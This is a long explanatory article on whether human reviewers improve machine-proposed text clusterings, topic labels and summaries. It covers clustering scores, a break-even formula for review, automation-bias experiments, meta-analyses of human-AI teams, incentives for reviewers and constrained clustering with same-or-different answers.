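# Human review of machine-proposed clusters, labels and summaries: how much correction is needed and when it helps

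## How machines propose groupings and how their quality is scored

Text clustering sorts a collection of texts into groups that nobody has defined in advance. Companies use it on customer questions, governments on answers to public consultations, and researchers on bodies of articles too large to read. For a long time the software produced only the groups, and a person had to work out what the texts in each group had in common. Large language models now write the names and summaries too, and can assign every text to a named group, so the person's job has shifted from sorting to checking. A *reviewer* receives the machine's *proposal* (a grouping, a label or a summary) and accepts, rejects or changes it.

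Such checking takes time and does not always improve the result. To find out whether it did, evaluators compare both the proposed grouping and the reviewed one with a *reference*, a grouping they treat as correct. People usually make the reference without having seen the proposal.

### From texts to named groups

Banking77 is a public test collection of 3,080 questions that customers asked an online bank. Each question has one of 77 labels for its purpose, such as changing a PIN. The machine gets the questions without the labels. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups the questions using only the vectors. K-means, a familiar algorithm, starts with k centres, a number the user must choose. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves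 each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until little changes. HDBSCAN, a common alternative, groups items in dense regions, determines the number of clusters automatically and leaves stray items unclustered.

Once clusters are formed, they need names. Islam (2026), in *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs*, ran HDBSCAN on social media posts about veganism and had a language model summarise each cluster from the five posts nearest its centre. The model then judged whether the summary fitted those posts. One cluster that failed this check combined advice on folic acid in pregnancy with insults traded over meat-eating, apparently because all the posts contained the words "vegan" and "animal". The method merged clusters with very similar summaries, such as two sets of motivational posts with nearly the same hashtags, one for Sundays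 and one for Fridays, and the model then wrote the labels. Because the summary and the check use the same five posts, a cluster can pass even if the posts further from its centre are mixed. A human reviewer who looks only at typical examples could also miss this.

Newer systems reverse the order and write the topics before grouping the texts. In *CLUSTERFUSION* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a list of topics with definitions from a sample of the texts, then assigns each text to one topic in a separate call. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) uses several agents running on Claude Opus 4.7. Some draft topic lists from different samples, another merges the drafts, and others test the merged list on new texts and recommend changes. The cheaper GPT-5-mini then assigns every text to a topic, at a cost of $22 for about 82,000 texts in seven collections. On Banking77,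 given the correct number of groups, this system put 84% of the questions in the right group, compared with 72% for k-means on OpenAI embeddings. On Reddit comments that the reference sorts by emotion, it placed only 35% correctly, so the quality of the groupings a reviewer starts from can vary widely.

### What a person can check, and how

Reviewers can separately check a proposal's partition (which items sit together), its names or summaries, and the assignment of each item. A good partition can have a bad name. In a Banking77 example from Löwe and Silcock, an agent read the question "I didn't receive the right amount of cash back" and the system defined a topic about loyalty rewards, but the customer meant that a cash machine had paid out the wrong sum. If names are written after the items are grouped, this kind of mistake misleads readers but moves no items, whereas if topics are defined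 first, it also harms the assignment, because the machine sorts items by those definitions. In this case, other complaints about cash machines fitted the topic badly until an agent rewrote it. Of the 48 questions finally assigned to the topic, 79% belonged there.

One edit to the topic list can therefore move many items, so it seems better to check the list before the items. Xu and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error comes from the list by giving GPT-4o the correct one. Accuracy rose from 68% to 89% on the bank questions and from 66% to 80% on 406 YouTube comments about OpenAI's Codex. They conclude that finding the topics is the bottleneck and that assignment has little room to improve. The bank results support this, but on the Codex comments the correct list removed 14 points of error and left 20. Reviewers of those comments would still have many single items to correct after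 repairing the list, even if they added every missing topic.

A person can do the checking in several ways, and they yield different kinds of evidence.

- *Reviewing a visible proposal.* The reviewer sees the machine's answer and edits it. In a tool that Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, built, users get a summary of a document and three candidate labels, and approve, revise or reject them. This is quick, but the suggestion may pull the judgement towards itself (anchoring).
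- *Judging blind and then comparing.* The person decides before seeing the machine's answer, and someone compares the two afterwards. Hoyle and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *ProxAnn*, use a partly blind form: people read texts from a cluster, work out for themselves what the category is, and apply it to further documents. If they cannot, the cluster is of little use to a reader, whatever its name.
- *Answering questions about pairs.* The person says only whether two items belong together. This needs no names and no list of topics, but 3,080 questions make about 4.7 million pairs, so something has to choose which ones to ask about.
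- *Checking a sample.* The person checks, say, 300 items drawn at random. If 45 are wrong, the error rate in the whole collection is about 15%, give or take four points. The items outside the sample stay as they were.

### Scoring a grouping

Suppose the reference puts six texts into two groups, {a,b,c} and {d,e,f}, and the machine proposes {a,b}, {c,d} and {e,f}. The simplest score is *purity*, which is the number of items in each proposed cluster that belong to its most frequent reference group, summed over all clusters and divided by the total number of items. Here purity is (2 + 1 + 2)/6, or 0.83.

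Other scores are based on pairs of items. Six items form 15 pairs. The reference grouping puts six of those pairs together, and the machine puts three together (ab, cd and ef). Two of the machine's three pairs are also in the reference, so *pairwise precision* is 2/3. The machine found only those two of the reference's six pairs, so *pairwise recall* is 1/3. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Here it is 0.44, which is closer to the lower of the two.

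The *Rand index* is the share of all pairs, together or apart, on which machine and reference agree. It is 10/15 here, which flatters the proposal, because most pairs belong apart and even a careless grouping gets many of those right. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) removes what chance would deliver:

ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

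The chance figure is the number of shared pairs expected if the items were shuffled at random while the group sizes stayed the same. With six reference pairs and three proposed pairs out of 15 possible pairs, it is 6 × 3/15 = 1.2. The maximum is the average of six and three, 4.5. With two shared pairs, ARI = (2 − 1.2)/(4.5 − 1.2), or about 0.24. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative score means they agree less than that.

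*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) is based on mutual information, a measure from information theory of how much knowing an item's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its reference group. NMI usually divides this by the average entropy of the two groupings, where entropy is the uncertainty about which group an item is in. The proposal scores 0.52.

A reviewer now moves c to the first cluster, then d to the last. The table gives the scores at each step and, for comparison, those of two useless groupings.

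| Grouping | Purity | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | F1 | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} {c,d} {e,f}, as proposed | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| {a,b,c} {d} {e,f}, after moving c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| {a,b,c} {d,e,f}, after moving d | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six groups of one | 1.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
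| One group of six | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Purity reaches 1 after the first move, while d is still alone in its cluster, so the second correction adds nothing to it. Purity is also 1 when every item has its own cluster, since a cluster of one cannot be mixed. Splitting clusters never lowers purity and merging them never raises it, so judging reviewers by purity would never show a benefit from merging. Pairwise F1 has the opposite weakness in this example, because it scores a single cluster of all six items above the machine's proposal. ARI gives 0 both to that single cluster and to the grouping with one item per cluster, neither of which is useful.

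NMI can give a high score to a proposal that splits the items into far too many groups. In the table, six groups of one score 0.56, more than the actual proposal, although *Evaluation of clustering*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, recommends NMI over purity because dividing by the entropies keeps the score low when every item is its own cluster. The same happens with larger datasets. Löwe and Silcock ran an older language-model method on 4,156 question titles from 121 Stack Exchange sites, and it produced 2,764 groups. Its NMI was 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 of k-means on OpenAI embeddings with the correct number of groups, but its ARI was 0.02, compared with 0.34 for k-means. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace the bias partly to the normalisation itself and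 show in tests on networks that it changes which algorithm scores best.

The choice of score can affect whether human help appears worthwhile. Li and colleagues compared several methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress. A fully automatic method using the small model Mistral-7B produced 317 topics and had the highest purity (0.75) but the lowest ARI (0.09). Their own tool, in which people approved or changed the labels, had the best ARI (0.45) but a purity of only 0.54, so the human work would look wasted if judged by purity alone.

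None of these scores depends on the names given to the groups. Xu and colleagues therefore scored names separately, by how close in meaning each proposed name was to the reference name. On the Codex comments, their method scored 0.52 and the methods that cluster first scored 0.27 to 0.29. Similarity to a reference name doesn't show whether the name helps anyone. Hoyle and Boyd-Graber report that automated measures of topic quality agree poorly with people's preferences.

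For labels on single items, the usual measures are F1, computed over labels instead of pairs, and *Cohen's kappa*. Precision is the share of the machine's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the machine gave. Kappa compares two labellers: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Suppose two people read 100 survey answers and each marks ten as complaints, with five in common. They agree on 90 answers, but two people marking ten each at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

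How often people agree also suggests how high a machine could reasonably score. The UK government evaluated Consult, a tool that drafts themes for public consultations and maps responses to them, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses. The reviewers left the machine's mapping unchanged for 73% of responses, and the overall F1 was 0.816. Two reviewers compared with each other gave identical themes for only 65%. Reviewers who edit a mapping already on the screen have a reason to leave it alone that reviewers working blind don't, so these figures don't establish that Consult is better than a person. The 65% does suggest that much of what counts as machine error on this task is ordinary disagreement about what a response means.

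### When several groupings are valid

People disagree partly because a collection often has more than one sensible grouping. For example, MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant, has two reference groupings for the same 2,974 requests, one into 60 intents and the other into 18 broad domains. A machine that reproduced either grouping perfectly would score well below 1 against the other.

Löwe and Silcock examined where their system disagreed with the 18 reference domains, against which it had scored an ARI of 0.62. It had split the calendar domain into meetings and personal reminders, and had grouped "raise volume" with the commands for lights and plugs. They consider both choices defensible. Other reference labels depended on knowledge that is not in the text. For example, "i need a cup of coffee" counts as a smart-home command because a connected coffee machine would carry it out.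 A reviewer who sees only the text could not be expected to restore that label, and might well remove it as an error.

In *Clustering*, Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009) called this use of class labels dangerous because an algorithm can find a very reasonable grouping and still score badly. They proposed evaluating a clustering by what its user wants to do with it, and the published version of *Clustering* (von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, 2012) keeps that proposal. A company that clusters songs only to speed up a recommender system can measure the recommendations and ignore whether the groups mean anything, but someone exploring survey answers for new ideas has no comparable measure.

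Suppose the user had wanted the six texts grouped into the pairs {a,b}, {c,d} and {e,f}. The proposal then has an ARI of 1. Moving c lowers it to 0.44, and then moving d lowers it to 0.24, although the same two moves counted as perfect corrections before. A reviewer who does not know the purpose of the grouping can work carefully and still make the result worse.

Telling the machine the purpose of the grouping takes less work than correcting it afterwards, though the gains are uneven. Löwe and Silcock's system accepts a rough number of groups and a sentence on what the grouping is for. Over their seven collections, the rough number raised the ARI by 0.10 on average and the sentence raised it by 0.05. On one set of assistant queries, dropping the sentence cut the ARI from 0.81 to 0.39. Some of that drop may be noise, because scores on this set vary widely between runs depending on how the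 system handles queries that belong in no group. On the 60 intents of MASSIVE, the system scored 0.68 without the sentence and 0.55 with it.

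## When a reviewer improves the result and when a reviewer makes it worse

A person who reviews a whole proposal changes its accuracy in two opposite ways: some wrong items become right, and some right items become wrong. Let *a* be the share of items the machine got right. The reviewer notices a share *d* of the errors and gives a share *c* of those the correct label, while the rest swap one wrong label for another. The reviewer also spoils a share *f* of the items that were right. After full review, the accuracy is

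a + (1 − a)dc − af

A fairly good reviewer might catch 60% of the machine's errors (d = 0.6), correctly fix 90% of those (c = 0.9), and spoil 2% of the items that were already right (f = 0.02). If the machine got 900 of 1,000 items right, this reviewer fixes 54 of the 100 errors and spoils 18 correct items, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93.6%. If the machine got 980 right, the reviewer fixes about 11 of the 20 errors but spoils about 20 correct items, so accuracy falls from 98% to about 97.1%.

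Review stops helping when the repairs equal the damage, (1 − a)dc = af, which gives a break-even accuracy of

a = dc / (dc + f)

The break-even point here is 0.54/0.56, or about 96.4%. It depends only on the ratio of f to dc, so a reviewer who fixes half as many errors and spoils half as many correct items has the same break-even point. To improve a proposal that is already 98% right, a reviewer who fixes 54% of the errors has to spoil fewer than 1.1% of the correct items.

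Checking also costs time. If one check costs k and one more correct item is worth v, review pays only while v[(1 − a)dc − af] is greater than k, which means while

a < (dc − k/v) / (dc + f)

Suppose a check takes 15 seconds and a wrong label wastes five minutes of someone's time later, so k/v is 0.05. The limit then drops to 87.5%. Reviewing the 90% proposal above would take 250 minutes and save 180. If k/v is as large as dc, full review never saves time overall, however bad the proposal is.

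*Counting the Bandages* (2026) covers the simpler case of a checker who never errs. Checking a draft on three companies' quarterly figures takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so full checking saves time once the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. With the imperfect reviewer from the example above and the same ratio of checking time to time lost, the error rate would have to exceed about 11.6%.

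d, c and f are fixed in the formula, but in experiments they vary a good deal with the kind of error, how common errors are and who is checking.

### What reviewers catch and what they spoil

The clearest figures come from medicine, where a biopsy or a later examination can settle who was right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists mark suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women. Four other radiologists saw the marks and made the final decision. In 1,760 double readings, the first reader was right 1,314 times (74.7%). The second readers corrected 213 of the 446 errors and changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones, which raised accuracy to 82.9%. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, so c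 is 1.

Most of that gain came from removing false alarms, which made up 193 of the 213 repairs. The balance was much closer for cancers, where the second readers caught 20 that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had marked. The formula counts every error alike, so a labelling project faces the same problem when one category matters more than the others.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the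 time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%.

These rates can be put into the formula by counting a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion as a repair, and a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion as damage.

| Reviewers | Errors fixed (dc) | Right items spoiled (f) | Break-even accuracy |
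|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 54.0% | 2.0% | 96% |
| Second readers, Sossavi and colleagues | 47.8% | 5.2% | 90% |
| Very experienced, Dratsch and colleagues | 45.5% | 17.7% | 72% |
| Moderately experienced, Dratsch and colleagues | 24.8% | 18.7% | 57% |
| Inexperienced, Dratsch and colleagues | 19.8% | 20.3% | 49% |

The suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would be right for about 62%, fewer than the suggestions they were checking, and very experienced ones for about 71%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the AI system was simulated and its error rate was high. Some of the "damage" may also be ordinary disagreement over neighbouring categories on the scale.

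A machine can also mislead reviewers by leaving something out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports another mammography experiment, in which the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had marked nothing. Readers also looked at those cases less, so they seem to have missed at least some of the cancers because they didn't search for them.

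*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these experiments to checking labels. In it, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted errors modelled on real mistakes by language models. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or row, but only 31% of errors that broke definitions in the instructions, such as what counts as a company-wide figure. A cluster assignment that contradicts the topic's definition is the same kind of error as this last group, since nothing in the text itself looks odd.

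Workers also rejected correct values. In one case, 79% called a correct figure wrong. To see that it was correct, they had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge a case requires can therefore push both d and f in the wrong direction.

The two rates also tend to move together. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one, and this extra work made them reject fewer values. As a result, they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and Beck and colleagues found no difference between the groups in their regression.

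Experts also override good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to a language model and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% on its own, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The physicians consulted the model rather than reviewing a finished answer, so the gap does not measure how often they wrongly overrode it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a study in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds, in studies of algorithmic advice, that people discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones.

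### When errors are rare

As a proposal improves, its remaining errors become harder to find. The machine has already handled the easy cases, and people also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one picture in ten showed a cancerous cell, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

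When reviewers decide by majority vote, adding a second and third helps only if each is more likely than not to catch the error. If each person is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.489 that is 0.484, slightly lower than for one person. When one cell in ten was cancerous, majorities of seven students missed more of the cancerous cells than individuals did, though voting reduced errors in most other conditions.

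Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an online platform for labelling medical images. One in five of the unlabelled pictures was cancerous. Users also judged pictures with known answers and got feedback on those. When one in five of the feedback pictures was also cancerous, individuals missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. They were therefore right on 80–85% of the pictures, hardly better than the 80% they would have got by calling every cell healthy. When half of the feedback pictures were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

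A correction to the combined answers did more. Some users gave probabilities instead of yes or no. The researchers rescaled each person's probabilities, averaged nine of them per picture, and rescaled the average with

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the probability before rescaling and q the one after it. They estimated α and β from the pictures with known answers. Users had systematically underrated the chance of cancer, and the rescaling moved many of their averages above one half. The combined labels then missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones. Yes-or-no votes from nine users missed 28%.

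The participants in these experiments did not see a machine's proposal, but someone checking a 95% accurate set of labels is also looking for a rare event, and seeing the label adds a reason to accept it. In the worked example, d = 0.6 is therefore probably too optimistic for the 98% proposal. The prevalence effect also reduces false alarms, so f = 0.02 may be too pessimistic. Whether the break-even point rises or falls depends on whether d or f drops faster, which a project has to measure on its own items. Five hundred random items from a 98% accurate proposal contain about ten errors, too few to estimate d reliably. Sending reviewers only the items most likely to be wrong makes errors more common in what they see, if there is a way to identify those items.

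### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Many experiments on human-AI work report the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, but most don't report d, c and f. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 such comparisons of accuracy from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

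The average combines two opposite effects. When humans alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a human made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula, people checking hotel reviews must have changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and people checking birds must have fixed at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also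 better at judging when to trust the AI, but this is a hypothesis because the tasks also differed in other ways.

The type of task also made a statistically significant difference. On decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, where people produced open-ended content, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but not distinguishable from zero, with only 34 comparisons. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change the result.

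The overall loss is less solid than the difference between situations. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation can use the better of the two alone only if it knows which is better, and finding out requires a reference. Taking the higher of two noisy averages also raises the baseline slightly, especially in small experiments. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) criticises the concept of complementarity, which is usually a yes-or-no measure of whether the pair beats both the human and the AI alone. For someone deciding whether to pay reviewers, the size of the gain matters more.

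In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second result rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, better models have evidently not eliminated the shortfall.

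People can still be right where models are wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the AI alone was right on 65.3% of 3,957 items, and groups of unassisted people were right on another 12.7%. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would therefore have scored 78.0%. No method in the study consistently achieved that gain, and raters who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors. Similarly, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tested 122 items where the model had low confidence, the model's help made people more accurate where it was right but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 items where it was wrong.

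These results are a reason to collect human judgements before people see the machine's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and language models. Groups that combined people and models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. Pooling takes more work than review, though, since somebody has to do the whole task without help.

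Review can also improve the result when the reviewer sees the machine's proposal before deciding. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people set stock orders after seeing a language model's recommendation, which drew on a conventional optimisation method. They scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two alternatives, the model alone and people working without it. That is an improvement of about 10%.

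### How far decision tasks resemble labelling

Assigning texts to a fixed list of topics is a decision task as Vaccaro and colleagues define it, and a person usually makes the final decision. The formula and the warning about strong machines should therefore both apply here. As models get better at labelling, AI alone will outperform people alone in more projects, and in such cases people's changes have lowered performance on average.

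The numbers apply less well to real proposals, because several of the experiments planted errors at rates that few people would accept in practice: 12 of 40 suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and four of the seven scored items in Beck and colleagues' study. High error rates favor suspicious reviewers. In the greenhouse gas task, workers with a poor opinion of AI rejected more values, including correct ones, and were still more accurate overall. If only 2% of the values had been wrong, the same readiness to object might well have made them less accurate.

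Labelling also has more possible answers than a test for cancer, where noticing an error is enough to fix it. With the 77 labels of Banking77, a reviewer who sees that a label is wrong still has to find the right one, so c can be well below 1. A text also often has more than one defensible label, so some changes that count as spoiling are not mistakes, which makes f look larger than it is.

The formula works poorly for the partition, names and summaries, because one good or bad edit, such as merging two clusters, can matter more than hundreds of single corrections. Naming a cluster or rewriting a summary is more like a creation task, and human-AI combinations had better results on those tasks, though the evidence is thinner.

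### Expertise, incentives and explanations

Experienced reviewers resist wrong suggestions better. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had falsely marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI, but in 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without the AI. With 30 readings per group, the experiment can't rule out a smaller effect on very experienced readers. Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists still followed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

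Experts may also gain less from machine suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Because experts cost more per item, their review stops being worth the money at a lower level of machine accuracy.

Training in how to use AI protects reviewers less than knowledge of the subject does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic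 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The course did not eliminate the harm from wrong advice. It may have reduced it somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small or too unlikely, or the workers may already have been trying and not known the answer, in which case no payment would have helped.

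Accuracy-based pay also fails in theory when the machine is good, because effort then adds little to a worker's expected pay. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends earlier work by Bastani and Cachon on workers who can simply submit the AI's answer. In a simple version of the model, effort e between 0 and 1 is also the chance of catching an error, and costs the worker e²/2. If the machine errs with probability p and each correct item earns R, effort raises expected pay by pRe, so the worker chooses e = pR. To get an effort of 0.6, the employer has to pay 6 per correct item when the error rate is 10%, and 30 when it is 2%. Yin and colleagues prove that under any pay rule based only on observed accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

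Their solution is to plant known errors and pay workers a bonus for each one they catch. If a share r of the items has a planted error and each catch earns b, the worker chooses effort e = rb, which does not depend on the machine's accuracy. With 5% planted errors, a bonus of 12 gives the same effort of 0.6. Effort never spoils a correct item in this model, so the model cannot show whether workers hunting for planted errors would also reject more good labels. The DiagnosUs results suggest they might, since false alarms rose when feedback contained more positive cases. Planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones, or workers will learn to tell them apart.

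The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its output. Those comparisons are between different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as exploratory. An explanation that points to evidence may be more useful than one that only gives arguments for the answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court filings for facts such as whether a debtor had agreed to a debt. With an assistant that cited passages in the documents, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster than without it. Citations save the reviewer from searching, so they can reduce the effort of checking as well as the number of missed errors.

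A confidence score is useful if it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people using the adviser beat both their own unaided accuracy and the adviser's.

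## Correcting a clustering with splits, merges and same-or-different answers

The number of corrections a clustering needs depends on their form, because one merge can fix as many texts as hundreds of single corrections. Reviewers can say whether two texts belong together, or look at whole clusters and ask for a split or a merge. In each case, an algorithm determines which texts to move.

### Must-link and cannot-link answers

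A *must-link* answer means that two items belong in the same group, and a *cannot-link* answer means that they belong in different groups. Because belonging to the same group is transitive, one answer often settles other pairs too. If a belongs with b and b belongs with c, then a belongs with c. If a belongs with b but b does not belong with c, then a does not belong with c. If a does not belong with b and b does not belong with c, a and c may or may not belong together.

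The six texts in the scoring example have the reference groups {a,b,c} and {d,e,f}. Five answers decide all 15 pairs: a–b, b–c, d–e and e–f belong together, and c–d do not. In general, sorting n items into k groups takes at least n − k "same" answers (must-links), which connect the items within each group, and k(k − 1)/2 "different" answers (cannot-links), one for each pair of groups. For the 3,080 bank questions and 77 groups of Banking77, the minimum is 3,003 + 2,926 = 5,929 answers. Someone would have to know the grouping already to pick exactly those pairs, so real projects need more answers.

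A constrained clustering algorithm combines the same-or-different answers with the machine's own similarities, which still determine where the items nobody has asked about go. *Iterative and Semi-Supervised Design of Chatbots Using Interactive Clustering* (Schild, Durantin and colleagues, 2022) tested three families of these algorithms.

- *COP k-means* puts each item in the nearest cluster that violates no answer. Sometimes every cluster conflicts with an answer, and the algorithm then needs an extra cluster for the leftover items.
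- *Constrained hierarchical clustering* starts with every item alone and repeatedly joins the most similar clusters. It joins must-linked items first and never joins two clusters that have a cannot-link between them.
- *Constrained spectral clustering* works from a table of similarities between all items. It sets the similarity to one for a must-link and to zero for a cannot-link. A single new answer can then change the grouping radically.

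These methods treat every answer as true, but *Optimized Algorithms for Text Clustering with LLM-Generated Constraints* (2026) gets its answers from language models, so it treats some must-links as soft and uses an algorithm that tolerates false ones.

### How many answers a complete grouping needs

A simple procedure can group a whole collection using only same-or-different answers. It keeps one representative of each group found so far and compares each new item with the representatives until one matches. If none matches, the item becomes the representative of a new group. No item needs more than k comparisons, so n items need at most about nk. For the bank questions this is about 237,000 answers, compared with 4.74 million for all pairs. If the groups are equally large and the representatives come in random order, the match is on average halfway down the list, which reduces the total to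 about 120,000. At five seconds an answer, that still takes 167 hours.

In the worst case, no procedure does much better, as Mazumdar and Saha (2016) show in *Clustering via Crowdsourcing*. If the procedure already knows one member of each group, an opponent can still answer "different" for as long as possible. After k − 2 such answers about an item, two groups are still open, so the procedure needs at least one more. Over the n − k unplaced items this adds up to (n − k)(k − 1) answers, or about 228,000 for the bank questions. Asking in random order does not change the order of magnitude, even if the groups have similar sizes.

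This argument ignores what the texts say. Mazumdar and Saha show that a machine's similarities can reduce the number of answers to the order of

k² log n / (μ₊ − μ₋)²

where μ₊ is the average similarity of two items from the same group and μ₋ that of two items from different groups. Here n appears only in the logarithm because, roughly speaking, the similarities can place the remaining items once the answers have established enough members of each group. With a gap of 0.5 between the averages, and ignoring the constant factor, the formula gives about 190,000 for the bank questions, which is hardly a saving. For a million texts in the same 77 groups it gives about 330,000, compared with 77 million for nk. The result also assumes that all similarities within groups follow one distribution and all similarities between groups another. Real topics are less regular, since questions about a lost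 card resemble questions about a stolen card much more than questions about exchange rates.

A project can also use the similarities to sort the representatives, so that the reviewer sees the most likely match first. If the right group is third on the list on average, grouping the bank questions takes about 9,000 same-or-different answers, plus about 2,900 to confirm that each of the 77 founding items starts a new group.

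A machine's proposal can also reduce the number of items to compare. Suppose it consists of 200 *pure* fragments, each containing items from only one reference group. One item can then represent its whole fragment, so merging the fragments into the 77 groups takes at most 200 × 77 = 15,400 comparisons.

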